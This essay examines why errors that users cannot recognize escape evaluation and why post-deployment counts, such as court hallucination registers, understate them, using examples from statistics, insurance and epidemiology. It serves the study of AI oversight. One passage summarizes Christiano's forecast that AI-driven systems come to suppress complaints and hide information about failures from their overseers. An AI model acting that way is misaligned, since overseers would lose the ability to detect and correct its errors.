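# AI errors that users cannot recognize, and why counts made after deployment miss them

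## Why an error must be recognized before it can be counted

Companies that build AI systems test them before release, and many organizations that use the systems have a person review the output. Some errors get past both checks. People learn about these errors mostly after deployment, when users complain, judges criticize lawyers, or hospitals file incident reports. An error is reported only if somebody notices that something is wrong, so a small number of reports doesn't necessarily mean the testing was good. Judging the testing by the number of reports may become less reliable as AI systems improve.

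If a lawyer asks a language model for a brief and the brief cites a court decision that does not exist, anyone with access to a legal database can search for the case name and find nothing. Opposing counsel has good reason to check.

In the second, a school authority asks a model whether a reading program raised test scores. There are 2,000 pupils in 40 schools, and half of the schools ran the program. The model writes code that compares the two groups of pupils. The code runs without a warning and prints a gain of 3 points with a standard error of 1, which most readers would take as solid. But the authority assigned the program school by school, and pupils in the same school resemble one another, so 2,000 pupils carry much less information than 2,000 independent ones would. With 50 pupils per school and a correlation of 0.1 between schoolmates' scores, the textbook correction multiplies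 the variance by 1 + (50 − 1) × 0.1 = 5.9. The standard error should be about 2.4, and a gain of 3 points could easily be noise. (The figures are invented, but the mistake is a familiar one.)

Nothing in the printout looks wrong. A statistician who knew how the authority had assigned the program would probably see the problem in minutes, but the official who ordered the analysis would probably never see it. Next year's scores won't do much to reveal it either, because scores change for many reasons.

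An *error* is wrong, misleading or missing content in an AI output that matters for how someone uses it. An *escaped error* is one that passed evaluation or review and reached real use. It results from an *evaluation failure*, in which testing or human review approved a faulty output or model. A *downstream checker* is any person or AI system that encounters the output after release and could notice the error, such as a user, client, patient, judge, opponent or auditor. *Recognition* happens when a checker identifies the error as an error, and the *recognition rate* is the share of escaped errors that are recognized. *Reporting* happens when a recognized error enters a given count, and the *reporting rate* is the share of recognized errors that enter that count. The *undercount* is the difference between the number of escaped errors and the number recorded.

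Complaints, recalls and court sanctions are *lagging indicators*, measures of harm or faults that have already occurred. The term suggests that they register an error late, which is roughly true of the invented court case, but they may never register the error in the school analysis.

### The argument and its weakest premise

The case against trusting field records runs as follows.

1. An escaped error enters the record only if a downstream checker recognizes it and reports it.
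2. Recognition takes knowledge of the subject, a reference to check the output against, and a reason to look.
3. Fields differ widely in how much of these their checkers have.
4. As models come to surpass their users, a growing share of the errors that remain lies beyond what those users can recognize.
5. So field records increasingly understate evaluation failure.

Premise 1 is close to a definition. It also covers an automatic monitor that flags a bad output, because the monitor counts as a checker. Premise 2 is nearly as safe if it is read as a claim about frequency. People sometimes find errors by chance when they had no reason to look for them, but this is unlikely to produce a high recognition rate.

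Premise 3 is an empirical claim, though few would dispute it. In *LLM-assisted medical documentation*, Satheakeerthy, Jesudason and colleagues (2025) infer from programmers' experience with AI assistants that such tools are safe where errors are easy to identify and contain. They then had LLaMA 3.3 complete the treatment plans in 20 eye-clinic notes, compared each plan with a medical officer's, and rated six of the 20 unsafe. In one, the officer had listed the patient for an operation to remove a tube, but the model proposed a return visit in six months. That error is hard to miss when the officer's plan is alongside. The researchers worry more about errors that their pilot was poorly suited to catch, such as a six-month review for a glaucoma patient with borderline compliance, who should come back in three. Six months is an ordinary interval, so a reader would have to connect it with the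 patient's compliance to see anything wrong.

The argument depends most on premise 4, which needs evidence. The premise is plausible because developers fix the errors they hear about, so the visible ones go first, and because users give stronger models harder work, further from what they could do themselves. Jan Leike argues in his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that the difficulty of the tasks humans can reliably evaluate does not scale with AI progress. He expects training on human ratings of model outputs to start failing at about the point where the tasks become too hard for the raters to evaluate. Leike works on the problem, but this is his expectation rather than a measurement.

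In a small experiment reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Writing*, Matsubara, Matsubara and Kotani (2026) asked ChatGPT-5 for a short article on placenta percreta, the most severe form of abnormally attached placenta. They supplied bullet points that were sound except for a deliberate trap, the suggestion that well-prepared secondary-level hospitals may now manage such cases. The article read well and all nine of its references were appropriate, but it repeated this suggestion, which the researchers, one of them a specialist in the condition, call potentially dangerous. When they asked the model to confirm the text, it added some caution, but its reply still described the framing as consistent with current thinking. A second article, on high cholesterol, recommended patience and left out the inherited form of the disease, which needs early and intensive treatment. A reader who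 had never heard of the inherited form would find nothing in the article to show that it was missing.

The authors suggest from this that progress in AI may reduce apparent errors while producing ones that are harder to recognize, which is premise 4 almost word for word. Their experiment can't establish this, and they acknowledge that it supports no definitive conclusions. They tested one model at one time, so they couldn't show a trend, and they planted the false claim in the percreta case themselves. A proper test would give the same tasks to weaker and stronger models, have specialists find every error, and then measure how many of those errors ordinary users find.

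Even if premise 4 is granted, the conclusion follows only if reporting does not improve enough to compensate. The conclusion also concerns the proportion of errors that go unrecognized. A much better model could make so few errors that the number of unrecognized ones falls while their share rises. Anybody who relies on the count should worry about the opposite case, in which errors become more common but the record looks better because users recognize a smaller share of them.

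### Goods whose quality the buyer cannot judge

Economists encountered a similar problem with repairs. In 1970, Phillip Nelson classified goods by when the buyer learns their quality. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter) illustrates his scheme with clothes, which a shopper can inspect before paying (a search good), and wine, which the buyer must drink to judge (an experience good). *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added the *credence good*, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it.

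In the stock example, a car needs only an adjustment to the motor, but the mechanic replaces the whole engine. The car runs, and as Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) point out in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, the owner does not perceive the difference. If the mechanic had done too little, the car would still be broken and the owner would come back. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, likewise note that the customer can typically judge whether the service was sufficient, but not whether it was necessary. Complaints to the garage will therefore record insufficient repairs but almost no unnecessary ones.

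Researchers who wanted to know how common unnecessary treatment is could not rely on patients' complaints. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person's chance of undergoing one of seven major operations was a third higher than that of a physician or a member of a physician's family. The comparison is loose, since doctors' families may be healthier or warier of surgery, but it did not depend on patients noticing that their treatment was unnecessary.

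Whether something is a credence good depends on the buyer. Dulleck and Kerschbamer remark that a customer who can make the diagnosis himself may not have this problem. Similarly, the school analysis is opaque to the official but routine work for the statistician, so calling an error unrecognizable makes sense only if we say who cannot recognize it.

The analogy has limits. This literature is mainly about experts who profit from cheating, and much of it concerns which prices, warranties and liability rules would keep them honest. A model doesn't profit from computing the wrong standard error. Liability may still motivate the company that sells the model to fix errors, but the company can fix only those it learns about. The car owner can also at least check whether the car starts. The official's closest equivalent is checking whether the code runs, and it ran despite the error.

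### Faults that lie dormant

Engineers call a fault latent when it is present in a system but has not yet shown itself. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a *failure* as the event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a *fault* is the judged or hypothesized cause of an error. A fault is active when it causes an error and dormant otherwise. For example, a program that mishandles a zero can run for years without a problem if nobody enters one. Even when a fault does cause an error, the error often never reaches the part of the system that users can perceive.

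In their vocabulary, wrong content in an AI output is already a failure, because they measure failure against the service the system ought to deliver, whether or not anyone minds. In the school example, the fault is whatever makes the model tend to treat clustered pupils as independent. The fault is dormant on data where the pupils are independent and active on the rest. When it is active, the official receives a wrong number, and a failure has occurred even though the official cannot recognize it.

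The idea of a *latent period*, the time between an error's release and its recognition, still applies. For the program that mishandles zeros, this period may end when someone enters a zero and sees nonsense on the screen. Nothing in the school analysis would expose its error so visibly, so its latent period could last until a rival researcher asks for the data, or might never end.

### Scalable oversight, and a forecast about complaints

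AI researchers came to the subject through training, where people have to tell a model which of its outputs are good. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) listed five practical problems that could lead to accidents with machine learning. One was an objective that is "too expensive to evaluate frequently", a problem now known as *scalable oversight*. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) paraphrases the original definition as the effective use of limited amounts of human oversight in training. Under this definition, the supervisor can tell good work from bad but lacks the resources to check it every time, so problems stay unnoticed because nobody checked.

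Bowman and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define scalable oversight differently, as the problem of supervising systems that potentially outperform us on most of the relevant skills. Premise 4 depends on this definition, which concerns ability. Later papers do not always distinguish the two definitions. *The Oversight Game* (2025) credits the 2016 paper with asking how to supervise systems whose capabilities may exceed the evaluators' ability to assess correctness, which is much closer to the question Bowman and colleagues ask. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) lists the cost of frequent evaluation and the difficulty of judging complex behavior as separate challenges.

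Bowman and colleagues also report evidence against premise 4. People who worked through chat with an unreliable model did substantially better on the test tasks than the model alone, and better than they did unaided. If tools can increase what users can recognize, the gap between model and user need not widen as fast as the models improve. However, *Comprehension Audits* (October 2026) finds no documented case of a frontier AI lab using such oversight protocols in production.

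Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, made a broader claim in the essay *What failure looks like* (2019). He argues that machine learning makes it much easier to pursue goals that can be measured over short periods, so society will pursue measurable stand-ins for what it wants. In one of his examples, law enforcement reduces complaints and increases people's reported sense of security. These changes may at first reflect less crime, but he predicts that they will eventually come from a false sense of security, hidden information about failures and suppressed complaints.

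In Christiano's account, people at first recognize problems, improve the measures and add restrictions. Then that job becomes too hard for human reasoning, and there may be no discrete point at which a consensus recognizes that things have gone wrong. Many people will still have a vague sense that something is off, and intellectual elites will argue in good faith about whether the state of affairs is good or bad. So people remain suspicious, but they no longer reach the shared recognition that leads to a correction. He adds in the essay's second half that a society good at stopping small failures early may get no medium-sized warnings before a large one.

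Christiano's account is a forecast, told as a story and without data. It is also a stronger claim than premise 4. In the numbered argument, the record gets worse because people can no longer recognize the errors they read, even if nobody is acting on the record. Christiano describes a system that drives complaints down because it was built to keep them low.

### Could not recognize, or did not check

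An error can go unreported because no checker could have recognized it, or because someone who could have recognized it did not look. These two cases correspond to the two definitions of scalable oversight. The essay *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* argues that the second case is more central, because humans would eventually understand any particular action of an AI system if they spent long enough on it, but the systems take too many actions for that. Economists have modeled the same idea. In *Trust, but Verify*, Kim (2025) lets the buyer of a credence good pay to verify the expert's recommendation, so how much stays hidden depends partly on the price of verification.

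The difference affects whether the undercount can be estimated. If the authority had bought a thousand analyses like the one of the reading program, it could pay a statistician to check fifty at random, and the share found faulty would be a fair estimate for the whole thousand. But if no available expert can recognize the errors, an audit finds none, just as it would if the work were good.

The line between the two is not sharp. The same essay concedes that some actions are so subtle that overseeing them would take more than an AI project's whole budget, and in those cases "could not" and "could not afford to" mean the same thing in practice. The line can also move over time. Satheakeerthy and colleagues discuss medical transcription tools that produce a complete note for a clinician to approve. The clinician may struggle to find errors in a large block of text, even ones she would spot in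 isolation. They also fear that clinicians who come to depend on such tools will lose some of their own skills. If so, a doctor could become unable to recognize errors that she now merely overlooks.

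## How the recorded count can fall while errors rise

If clinicians lose some of their skill at spotting bad notes, a hospital will log fewer bad notes even though its transcription tool has not improved. The number of errors on record is the product of three quantities:

recorded errors = escaped errors × recognition rate × reporting rate

The recorded count is the number of errors that reach users, multiplied by the share users recognize and the share of those they report. If 1,000 errors reach users, and they recognize 30% and report half of those, the recorded count is 150.

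Epidemiologists run the same arithmetic backwards to estimate how many people had a disease. *Measuring underreporting and under-ascertainment in infectious disease datasets* (Gibbons, Mangen and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which 90% of infected people have symptoms, 60% of those see a doctor, and 55% of the cases that doctors see are reported to the health authorities. Dividing one by each share gives multipliers of about 1.1, 1.7 and 1.8, which together mean that each reported case represents about 3.4 infections. Like the school official with the wrong standard error, an infected person without symptoms has no reason to think that something is wrong.

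### Does a constant undercount matter?

A company can track its progress with a count it knows is too low, as long as the share of errors that gets recorded stays the same. For example, if one error in twenty is always recorded, the count halves when the number of errors halves.

The trend in the record matches the trend in errors whenever the recognition rate multiplied by the reporting rate stays the same, so a large undercount alone doesn't make the recorded trend misleading. For the trend to mislead, the recognition rate must change over time, or differ between kinds of error while the mix of errors changes. In the second case, the trend can mislead even if users get no worse at spotting any kind of error.

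In disease surveillance, the share of cases that gets recorded varies. Gibbons and colleagues found that the right multiplier often depends on the disease, the country, and the patient's age and sex. *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (Stoner, Economou and Drummond, 2018) cites World Health Organization estimates that Brazil detected 91% of its tuberculosis cases in 2012, 84% in 2013 and 87% in 2014. Even with no change in the disease, the drop from 91% to 84% would have cut recorded cases by about 8%. The law requires doctors to report tuberculosis. Most users of AI systems have no such duty to report errors, so it would be surprising if they were more consistent, but only experiments with known errors can measure what share of errors users recognize.

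### Two kinds of error

Suppose, using invented figures, that a model makes 100 obvious errors, like the court decision that does not exist, and 100 subtle ones, like the wrong standard error. Evaluators catch 90% of the obvious errors and 20% of the subtle ones, so 10 obvious and 80 subtle errors reach users. Users recognize 80% of these obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, or 8 of each. If they report every error they recognize, 16 of the 90 errors that reached them are recorded, a recognition rate of 18%.

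If the company had released everything without evaluation, users would have recognized 80 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones, or 45% of the 200. Users are equally skilled in both cases, but their recognition rate is lower after evaluation because the evaluators have already removed most of the errors that users would have caught, leaving mostly errors that neither group is good at catching.

User reports are therefore a poor check on evaluation when users and evaluators miss the same kinds of errors, but a much better one when they miss different kinds. If the evaluators had instead caught 20% of the obvious errors and 90% of the subtle ones, 90 errors would still have escaped, but users would have recognized 65 of them. Something like this could happen where users know things that evaluators don't, such as their own medical history.

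Shared blind spots can also make better testing look more effective than it is. Suppose the evaluators in the original example learn to catch every obvious error but get no better at catching subtle ones. Escaped errors fall by 11%, from 90 to 80, but recorded errors fall from 16 to 8, so the company may conclude that it has halved its errors.

### A successor model

The company then releases a new model. It makes 20 obvious errors and 120 subtle ones, perhaps because users have started to give it harder work. Evaluators and users are as good at recognizing each kind of error as they were before. 2 obvious and 96 subtle errors escape, 98 in all, and users recognize on average 11.2 of them. The recorded count has fallen by 30%, while the number of escaped errors has risen by 9%.

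The new model makes 140 errors in total instead of 200, so it could reasonably be called better. But more of its errors reach users, and the company has fewer complaints to learn from.

The recorded count can also fall when escaped errors fall. If the successor makes 20 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones, 42 escape and users recognize 5.6. Escaped errors fall by 53% and the recorded count by 65%, so the improvement is real but smaller than the record suggests.

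| Invented case | Errors made (obvious + subtle) | Escaped | Recorded | Recognition rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100 + 100 | 90 | 16 | 18% |
| Successor with more subtle errors | 20 + 120 | 98 | 11.2 | 11% |
| Successor with fewer subtle errors | 20 + 50 | 42 | 5.6 | 13% |

The two successors differ in how many subtle errors they make. An escaped obvious error adds 0.8 to the record on average and a subtle one adds 0.1, so removing one obvious error offsets eight new subtle ones in the record. Both successors let through 8 fewer obvious errors than the original model. The total number of escaped errors therefore rises if more than 8 additional subtle errors escape, but the record still falls as long as fewer than 64 do. Since evaluators catch a fifth of the subtle errors, the record falls while escaped errors rise if the successor makes between 110 and 180 subtle errors.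 Below 110 the record correctly shows an improvement, and above 180 it rises, which warns the company. If users recognized both kinds of error equally often, this range would disappear, and only the harmless constant undercount would remain.

The company can't tell from the total which case it is in. A record of 11.2 could come from 14 escaped errors, if all of them were obvious, or from 112, if all of them were subtle. Stoner and colleagues point out that a high rate of events with a low chance of reporting can produce the same recorded counts as a low rate with a high chance. An analyst can't distinguish the two from the counts alone, and needs either some places where the record is known to be complete or outside information about the reporting rate. Stoner and colleagues had no complete local counts for tuberculosis in Brazil, so they relied on outside information.

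The paper adds that its model cannot automatically determine whether a factor affects the events or the reporting of them. The same problem would arise with AI errors. If hospitals with more specialists report more errors in AI output, the specialists may be recognizing more of them, or they may be using the AI system on harder cases.

Sorting the reports by kind helps somewhat. In the first successor case, reports of obvious errors fall from 8 to 1.6, while reports of subtle ones rise 20%, from 8 to 9.6, which matches the increase in escaped subtle errors. However, a real company could easily mistake so small a change for chance. The method also assumes that users keep recognizing the same share of subtle errors, and it cannot detect a kind of error that nobody recognizes, because nobody reports it.

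### Errors that surface late

Many errors are recorded only after a delay, which distorts comparisons between old and new systems. The discussion so far has left out this delay by treating every error as recorded either immediately or never.

Suppose that each error that will ever surface has the same chance of surfacing each month, and that the median latent period is 24 months. The share that has surfaced after *t* months is then 1 − 2^(−*t*/24), or about 16% after six months. In a batch of AI-written analyses delivered two years ago, half of these errors have surfaced, compared with only 16% in a batch delivered six months ago. The new batch could therefore contain three times as many errors and still have slightly fewer on record.

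Delay can also make things look worse than they are. *Nowcasting the COVID‐19 pandemic in Bavaria* estimates that the number of people falling ill each day levelled off around March 20, 2020 and then declined. The daily number of reported cases was still climbing fast because earlier infections were still being reported.

Insurers must set money aside for accidents that have happened but that nobody has reported to them yet. They call these claims *incurred but not reported*. They usually estimate what they will owe with the *chain ladder*, a method that *Outstanding Claims Reserves* (Hardy, 2022) explains to trainee actuaries. The insurer groups past accidents by year and measures how the total paid for each group grew over time. In Hardy's illustrative figures, the total typically grew by about 44% between the end of the accident year and the end of the next. The insurer had paid 7,014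 for 2020 accidents by the end of that year, so it should expect to have paid about 10,070 by the end of 2021. Applying the smaller growth factors for later years gives a final total of 11,413. The same method works on the number of claims reported.

Epidemiologists borrowed the idea and call it *nowcasting*. *Nowcasting by Bayesian Smoothing* (McGough, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) traces it to the insurance literature and mentions its use in the 1980s and 1990s for AIDS, which takes years to develop after infection. *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data* (Johnson, Tang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the basic step with a health agency that has received 4 reports for the latest date. Past experience suggests that 40% of cases are reported this quickly, so the agency should expect 4 / 0.4 = 10 in total.

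These corrections assume that past delays are a good guide to future ones, and they become less reliable when few cases arrive early. Hardy puts the share settled in the year of the accident at around 40% for motor claims, but at only about 1% of eventual losses for medical malpractice. Some of that delay comes from legal argument, and some from injuries that may not be apparent for a while. An insurer that has seen 1% of the total must multiply it by a hundred, which also multiplies any mistake in the 1%. A company that replaces its AI model every year must also make estimates for each new model before it has seen the full pattern of delays for the old one, so it has to assume that errors in the new model's output will surface as quickly as the old model's did. If the new errors are subtler, they probably won't.

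Even a perfect correction for delay estimates only the errors that will eventually surface. McGough and colleagues define their target as the number of cases eventually reported. If the original model's 16 recognizable errors in the invented example surface with a median delay of 24 months, the record holds about 2.5 of them after six months. Dividing by 0.16, the share that has surfaced by then, gives 16. This is the right answer to the insurer's question, but 90 errors escaped. The same correction gives 11.2 for the first successor, so the company would still see a fall of 30%.

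Insurers can tolerate this because injured people usually have a reason to come forward. A University of Oslo teaching note gives the example of whiplash, where the pain may begin years after the crash, and notes that experience shows these injuries do appear. The school official has no comparable reason to come back and complain about a standard error. Early on, it is also impossible to tell an error that will take a very long time to surface from one that never will, since neither has produced a report.

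### Checking only what already looks wrong

Researchers who assess medical tests have a closely related problem. To find out how many cancers a scan misses, doctors would have to biopsy patients whose scans looked normal, which they rarely have a reason to do. If researchers calculate the scan's accuracy from the biopsied patients alone, their estimate is distorted by *verification bias*.

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives a hypothetical example with 500 patients. The scan is abnormal in 100 of them, of whom 75 have a biopsy and 50 turn out to have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of those 40 have cancer. Among the biopsied patients, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But if the biopsied patients are typical of their groups, about 67 patients with abnormal scans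 and 50 with normal scans have cancer, so the scan detected only 57% of cancers. Begg and Greenes proposed this second calculation as a correction in 1983.

Evaluating an AI system is like the scan, and users' recognition of errors after release is like the biopsy. In the invented example, evaluators caught 110 of the original model's 200 errors, or 55%. The company knows only about those 110 and the 16 that users reported, so it will think its evaluators caught 87%. They caught 42 of the first successor's 140 errors, or 30%, but the company will think they caught 79%. The company would see a modest decline, although its evaluation had become little more than half as effective.

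The correction would help only if the outputs that users check after release are typical of all those that evaluators approved. Begg and Greenes's method assumes that only the test result affects who gets verified. Users mostly check outputs that look odd or have already caused trouble, so this assumption is unlikely to hold. A biopsy is also nearly conclusive, whereas a user who finds nothing wrong with an output may have missed an error.

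Even when the correction's assumption holds, a few cases can change the corrected figure greatly. Cronin and Vickers show that if only one of the 40 biopsies after a normal scan had found cancer, the corrected figure would be 87% instead of 57%, and if none had, it would be 100%. They found a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported 100% after correction. No missed cases had been found among the patients who had the follow-up examination, and Cronin and Vickers calculate that a single one would have lowered the figure to 70%. An AI company with no complaints would likewise get a perfect score for its testing. The Catalog of Bias' *Verification bias* entry suggests applying the reference test to a random sample, as the school authority would by having a statistician check fifty of its analyses.

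Machine learning researchers call this the *selective labels* problem. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, discuss bail decisions, where researchers can see whether a defendant returns to court only if the judge released him. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the same difficulty at a small-loan company he advised. The company had repayment data only for the applicants its loan officers had accepted, so nobody could tell how an AI system would do if it accepted some of those they had refused. Without further assumptions, an analyst can only report a range, from the result if all of those people default to the result if none do. For AI errors, the range is too wide to be useful. If users report 16 errors in 10,000 outputs and nobody has checked the rest, the number of faulty outputs could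 be anything from 16 to 10,000.

Lakkaraju and colleagues narrow the gap by using differences between decision-makers. A lenient judge releases more defendants, so researchers see more outcomes. Similarly, a company could learn a lot from the few customers who check nearly everything. But *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that the standard corrections assume every case has some chance of being observed. This is rarely reasonable, because some cases look so clear that every expert treats them the same way. The school analysis is such a case if no official would ever send so clean a printout to a statistician.

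Training an automatic evaluator on the errors that users have reported is also risky. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, trained three AI models that read electrocardiograms (ECGs), using data from patients whom doctors had sent for cardiac catheterization, an invasive heart test. The models had to predict which patients would then have a blocked artery treated. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.740 to 0.770 among the tested patients. Among untested patients, they scored 0.381 to 0.478, which is worse than chance.

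The researchers' explanation is that doctors use information the models never see. A patient with a normal ECG gets the invasive test only if something else is alarming, such as the symptoms. Among tested patients, then, a normal ECG can be associated with serious disease, and a model may learn to treat it as a warning sign. Among everyone else a normal ECG is reassuring, so a model that has learned this ranks them in the wrong order. Untested patients have no catheterization result, so the researchers scored the models on deaths and other major cardiac events within 30 days instead, and some of the drop may come from that change. Still, they reproduced the effect in a simulation where they knew all the probabilities, so the mechanism is at least possible. In the same way, an evaluator trained on complaints could learn what makes users complain and do badly on the errors they never notice.

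### When the count is too high

Field records can also include false reports and duplicates. A user who misremembers the law may report a correct answer as wrong, and a judge and an opposing lawyer may both report the same invented case. A raw count of reports will include these entries, although they are not additional recorded errors in the sense of the identity. They don't usefully offset the undercount. If users of the original model had sent 100 false alarms along with their 16 genuine reports, the company would have 116 reports for 90 escaped errors and would still know nothing about 74 of those errors.

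Growing use, by contrast, adds real errors. If people use a model twice as much and it errs 25% less often, the number of escaped errors rises by half. That increase matters for total harm, but it doesn't show that the model has become worse. Anyone who knows the number of outputs can correct for growing use by dividing the number of errors by it.

Growing attention is harder to correct for because it changes the recognition rate. Gibbons and colleagues expect surveillance to capture a larger share of cases in outbreak years, particularly when media coverage is intensive, since more people see a doctor and doctors order more tests. A widely reported AI failure could have the same effect. If it made users of the original model check more carefully, so that they recognized 20% of the subtle errors instead of 10%, the recorded count would rise from 16 to 24 even though the number of errors had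 not changed. When users lost interest, the count would drop back to 16, and the company might well mistakenly attribute the drop to its latest fix.

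## Registers of reported errors in courts, hospitals and medical devices

The legal profession has seen a similar rise in attention. In June 2023 a New York judge penalized two lawyers over a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had invented. Judges now know to look for fake citations, and several people keep lists of known cases. Hospitals and device makers have kept records of things that went wrong for much longer. A register can't by itself show what everybody missed, but auditors have measured how much hospital registers miss, and some cancer screening programs routinely measure what they miss.

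### What it takes to enter the court register

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, maintains a public database of court decisions about AI "hallucinations", meaning material that an AI system made up. It covers decisions in which the court found or implied that a party relied on such material and discussed the use of AI in more than a passing reference. Charlotin also includes some decisions in which one side alleged AI use but nobody confirmed it, which he calls a judgment call. He says he does not track fake citations more broadly.

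A fake citation enters Charlotin's database only if somebody notices it, the judge writes about it, and Charlotin or one of his contributors finds the decision. If a lawyer spots an invented case in an opponent's draft and persuades the opponent to withdraw it, or if a judge ignores the citation without comment, the database gains no entry.

The database has still grown quickly. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) reports 149 cases on June 9, 2025 and 690 on December 16. A blog post, *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026), reports 1,545 on June 4, 2026. Vaquill (2026), which sells legal data, found 2,184 on Charlotin's page after his October 10 update, including 1,492 from the United States.

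A smaller British register has grown in the same way. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, the barrister Matthew Lee (2026) recalls that he knew of two or three British cases in February 2025 and expected better technology to have largely solved the problem by 2026. His list reached 100 entries in October 2026. It mixes confirmed, suspected and disputed cases, and he warns that an entry isn't proof that anybody used AI. People invented and garbled citations before language models existed, so both registers probably contain some errors that no AI system made.

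Most of the people in these registers had no lawyer. Vaquill counts 885 such entries among the 1,492 American ones, and Lee puts the British share at 64%. People without lawyers may misuse AI more, but they also often face a professional opponent who checks their citations, so their errors may be recognized more often. Either would raise their numbers in the registers. Lee says that his figures do not establish comparative rates of error, and Vaquill points out that nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings were never challenged.

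### Why lawyers catch more than most people do

Law is close to the best setting for recognizing AI errors. The records are public, the opposing side has a motive to check them, and a judge has to read the brief before ruling on it. Hardly anyone else who uses a language model has an opponent who is paid to examine the output.

Judges are an imperfect check on AI errors because they use these tools too. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a federal judge in Mississippi whose temporary restraining order cited a nonexistent appellate decision, misidentified the parties, and attributed declarations to fictitious people. The district court acknowledged that a law clerk had used a generative AI tool. In October 2026 the appeals court took the case away from the judge. The order was public and blocked a state law, so the losing side had good reason to read it closely.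 A similar mistake in an internal memo would have been much more likely to remain uncorrected.

How much the adversary helps also depends on the error. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, sorts AI's legal mistakes by what it takes to catch them:

- A fake citation falls to a simple lookup. Her organization, the Free Law Project, offers a free tool that matches citations against more than 18 million real ones.
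- If the case is real but does not support the point, somebody has to read it carefully.
- If a later court has overturned the case, the reader needs a citator, a service that tracks which decisions are still good law.
- If the brief concedes a point it should have fought, only a lawyer who knows the client and the case will see it.

The last kind of error, such as a needless concession, is the least likely to be reported. Opposing lawyers have good reason to expose a misdescribed case, but a needless concession helps their side, so they have good reason not to mention it. The judge has no particular duty to point it out either. Hicks cites tests of AI-written briefs in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. Passages with these errors look like ordinary legal writing and rest on real cases. They harm the client,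 who relied on a lawyer or a chatbot because he couldn't judge such things himself. A register of court decisions will therefore contain almost none of these errors, however common they are.

### Has the problem levelled off, or become harder to see?

In September 2026 Charlotin said that the cases had plateaued, and he credited better tools and higher awareness. The total is still rising, so he must have meant the number of new cases. The dated counts allow a rough check of his claim.

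| Date | Cases in the database | Average added per day since the previous date | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9, 2025 | 149 | – | eDiscovery Today |
| December 16, 2025 | 690 | 2.8 | eDiscovery Today |
| June 4, 2026 | 1,545 | 5.0 | *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* |
| October 10, 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 | Vaquill |

The pace of additions to the database nearly doubled between 2025 and the first half of 2026, then leveled off at its highest rate so far. Within the last interval, additions averaged 5.1 a day up to September 5, when the database held 2,022 entries, and 4.6 a day afterward. That difference could easily be chance.

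If AI use in legal work kept growing over this period, a flat number of new cases would mean fewer recorded cases per AI-assisted filing. Charlotin's explanation fits this well, since newer tools look up real decisions and a lawyer who has read about other lawyers' fines will check her citations.

But the identity from the previous section allows another explanation, which is that AI systems have stopped inventing court decisions and started misdescribing real ones. New cases would level off then too, because a reader needs a minute to catch an invented decision and perhaps an hour to catch a misdescribed one.

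Some older evidence suggests that retrieval tools behave like this. Magesh and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested legal research products that look up real documents before answering. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or if it cited a source that did not support the claim. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) gives the resulting hallucination rates as 17% to 33%. The products date from 2024, so the rates are out of date, but the kind of error is still relevant because a tool can retrieve a real case and be wrong about what the court decided.

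There are also more mundane explanations. freeCodeCamp's *That's Embarrassing* reports, at second hand, that the maintainers say they can't keep up with new cases. If they can process only about five a day, the count would flatten no matter what happened in the courts. Judges may also have grown tired of the subject. If a judge in 2026 gives a fake citation half a sentence, where a judge in 2024 wrote three pages, the register leaves the decision out because it requires more than a passing reference.

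The earlier growth could have come from more errors or from better detection. In December 2025, eDiscovery Today asked why, if people were merely getting better at identifying cases, nobody had since found a batch from 2023 or 2024. The lack of such a batch counts against the idea that Charlotin had become better at finding decisions, because the old decisions can still be found. But judges may still have become better at spotting fakes, because if a judge in 2023 relied on an invented case and nobody noticed, there is no decision about it to find.

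### The mix of errors on record

If AI errors in court were shifting from invented cases to misdescribed ones, the mix of errors in the database might show it. Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026), which covers incidents up to mid-December 2025, found that fabricated citations were the most common error, though misrepresented precedents and false quotations were also frequent. A later analysis of 3,609 errors by the company LawDistrict found 53% fabricated citations, 26% misrepresentations of real cases, and 20% false quotations, according to Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings*.

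A copy of Charlotin's database from January 2026 lists 50 decisions dated January 9 to 23, containing 154 errors in total. About 60% of the errors were fabrications, 25% misrepresentations and 14% false quotations, and the remaining two were reliance on overturned cases. The share of misrepresentations was practically the same as in LawDistrict's larger collection. Fabrications had a somewhat larger share and false quotations a smaller one, but these differences mean little because a single decision supplied 14 of the errors. The comparison shows no sign of a move towards misrepresentation, although LawDistrict's figures may include the January decisions along with older ones, which would hide a recent shift.

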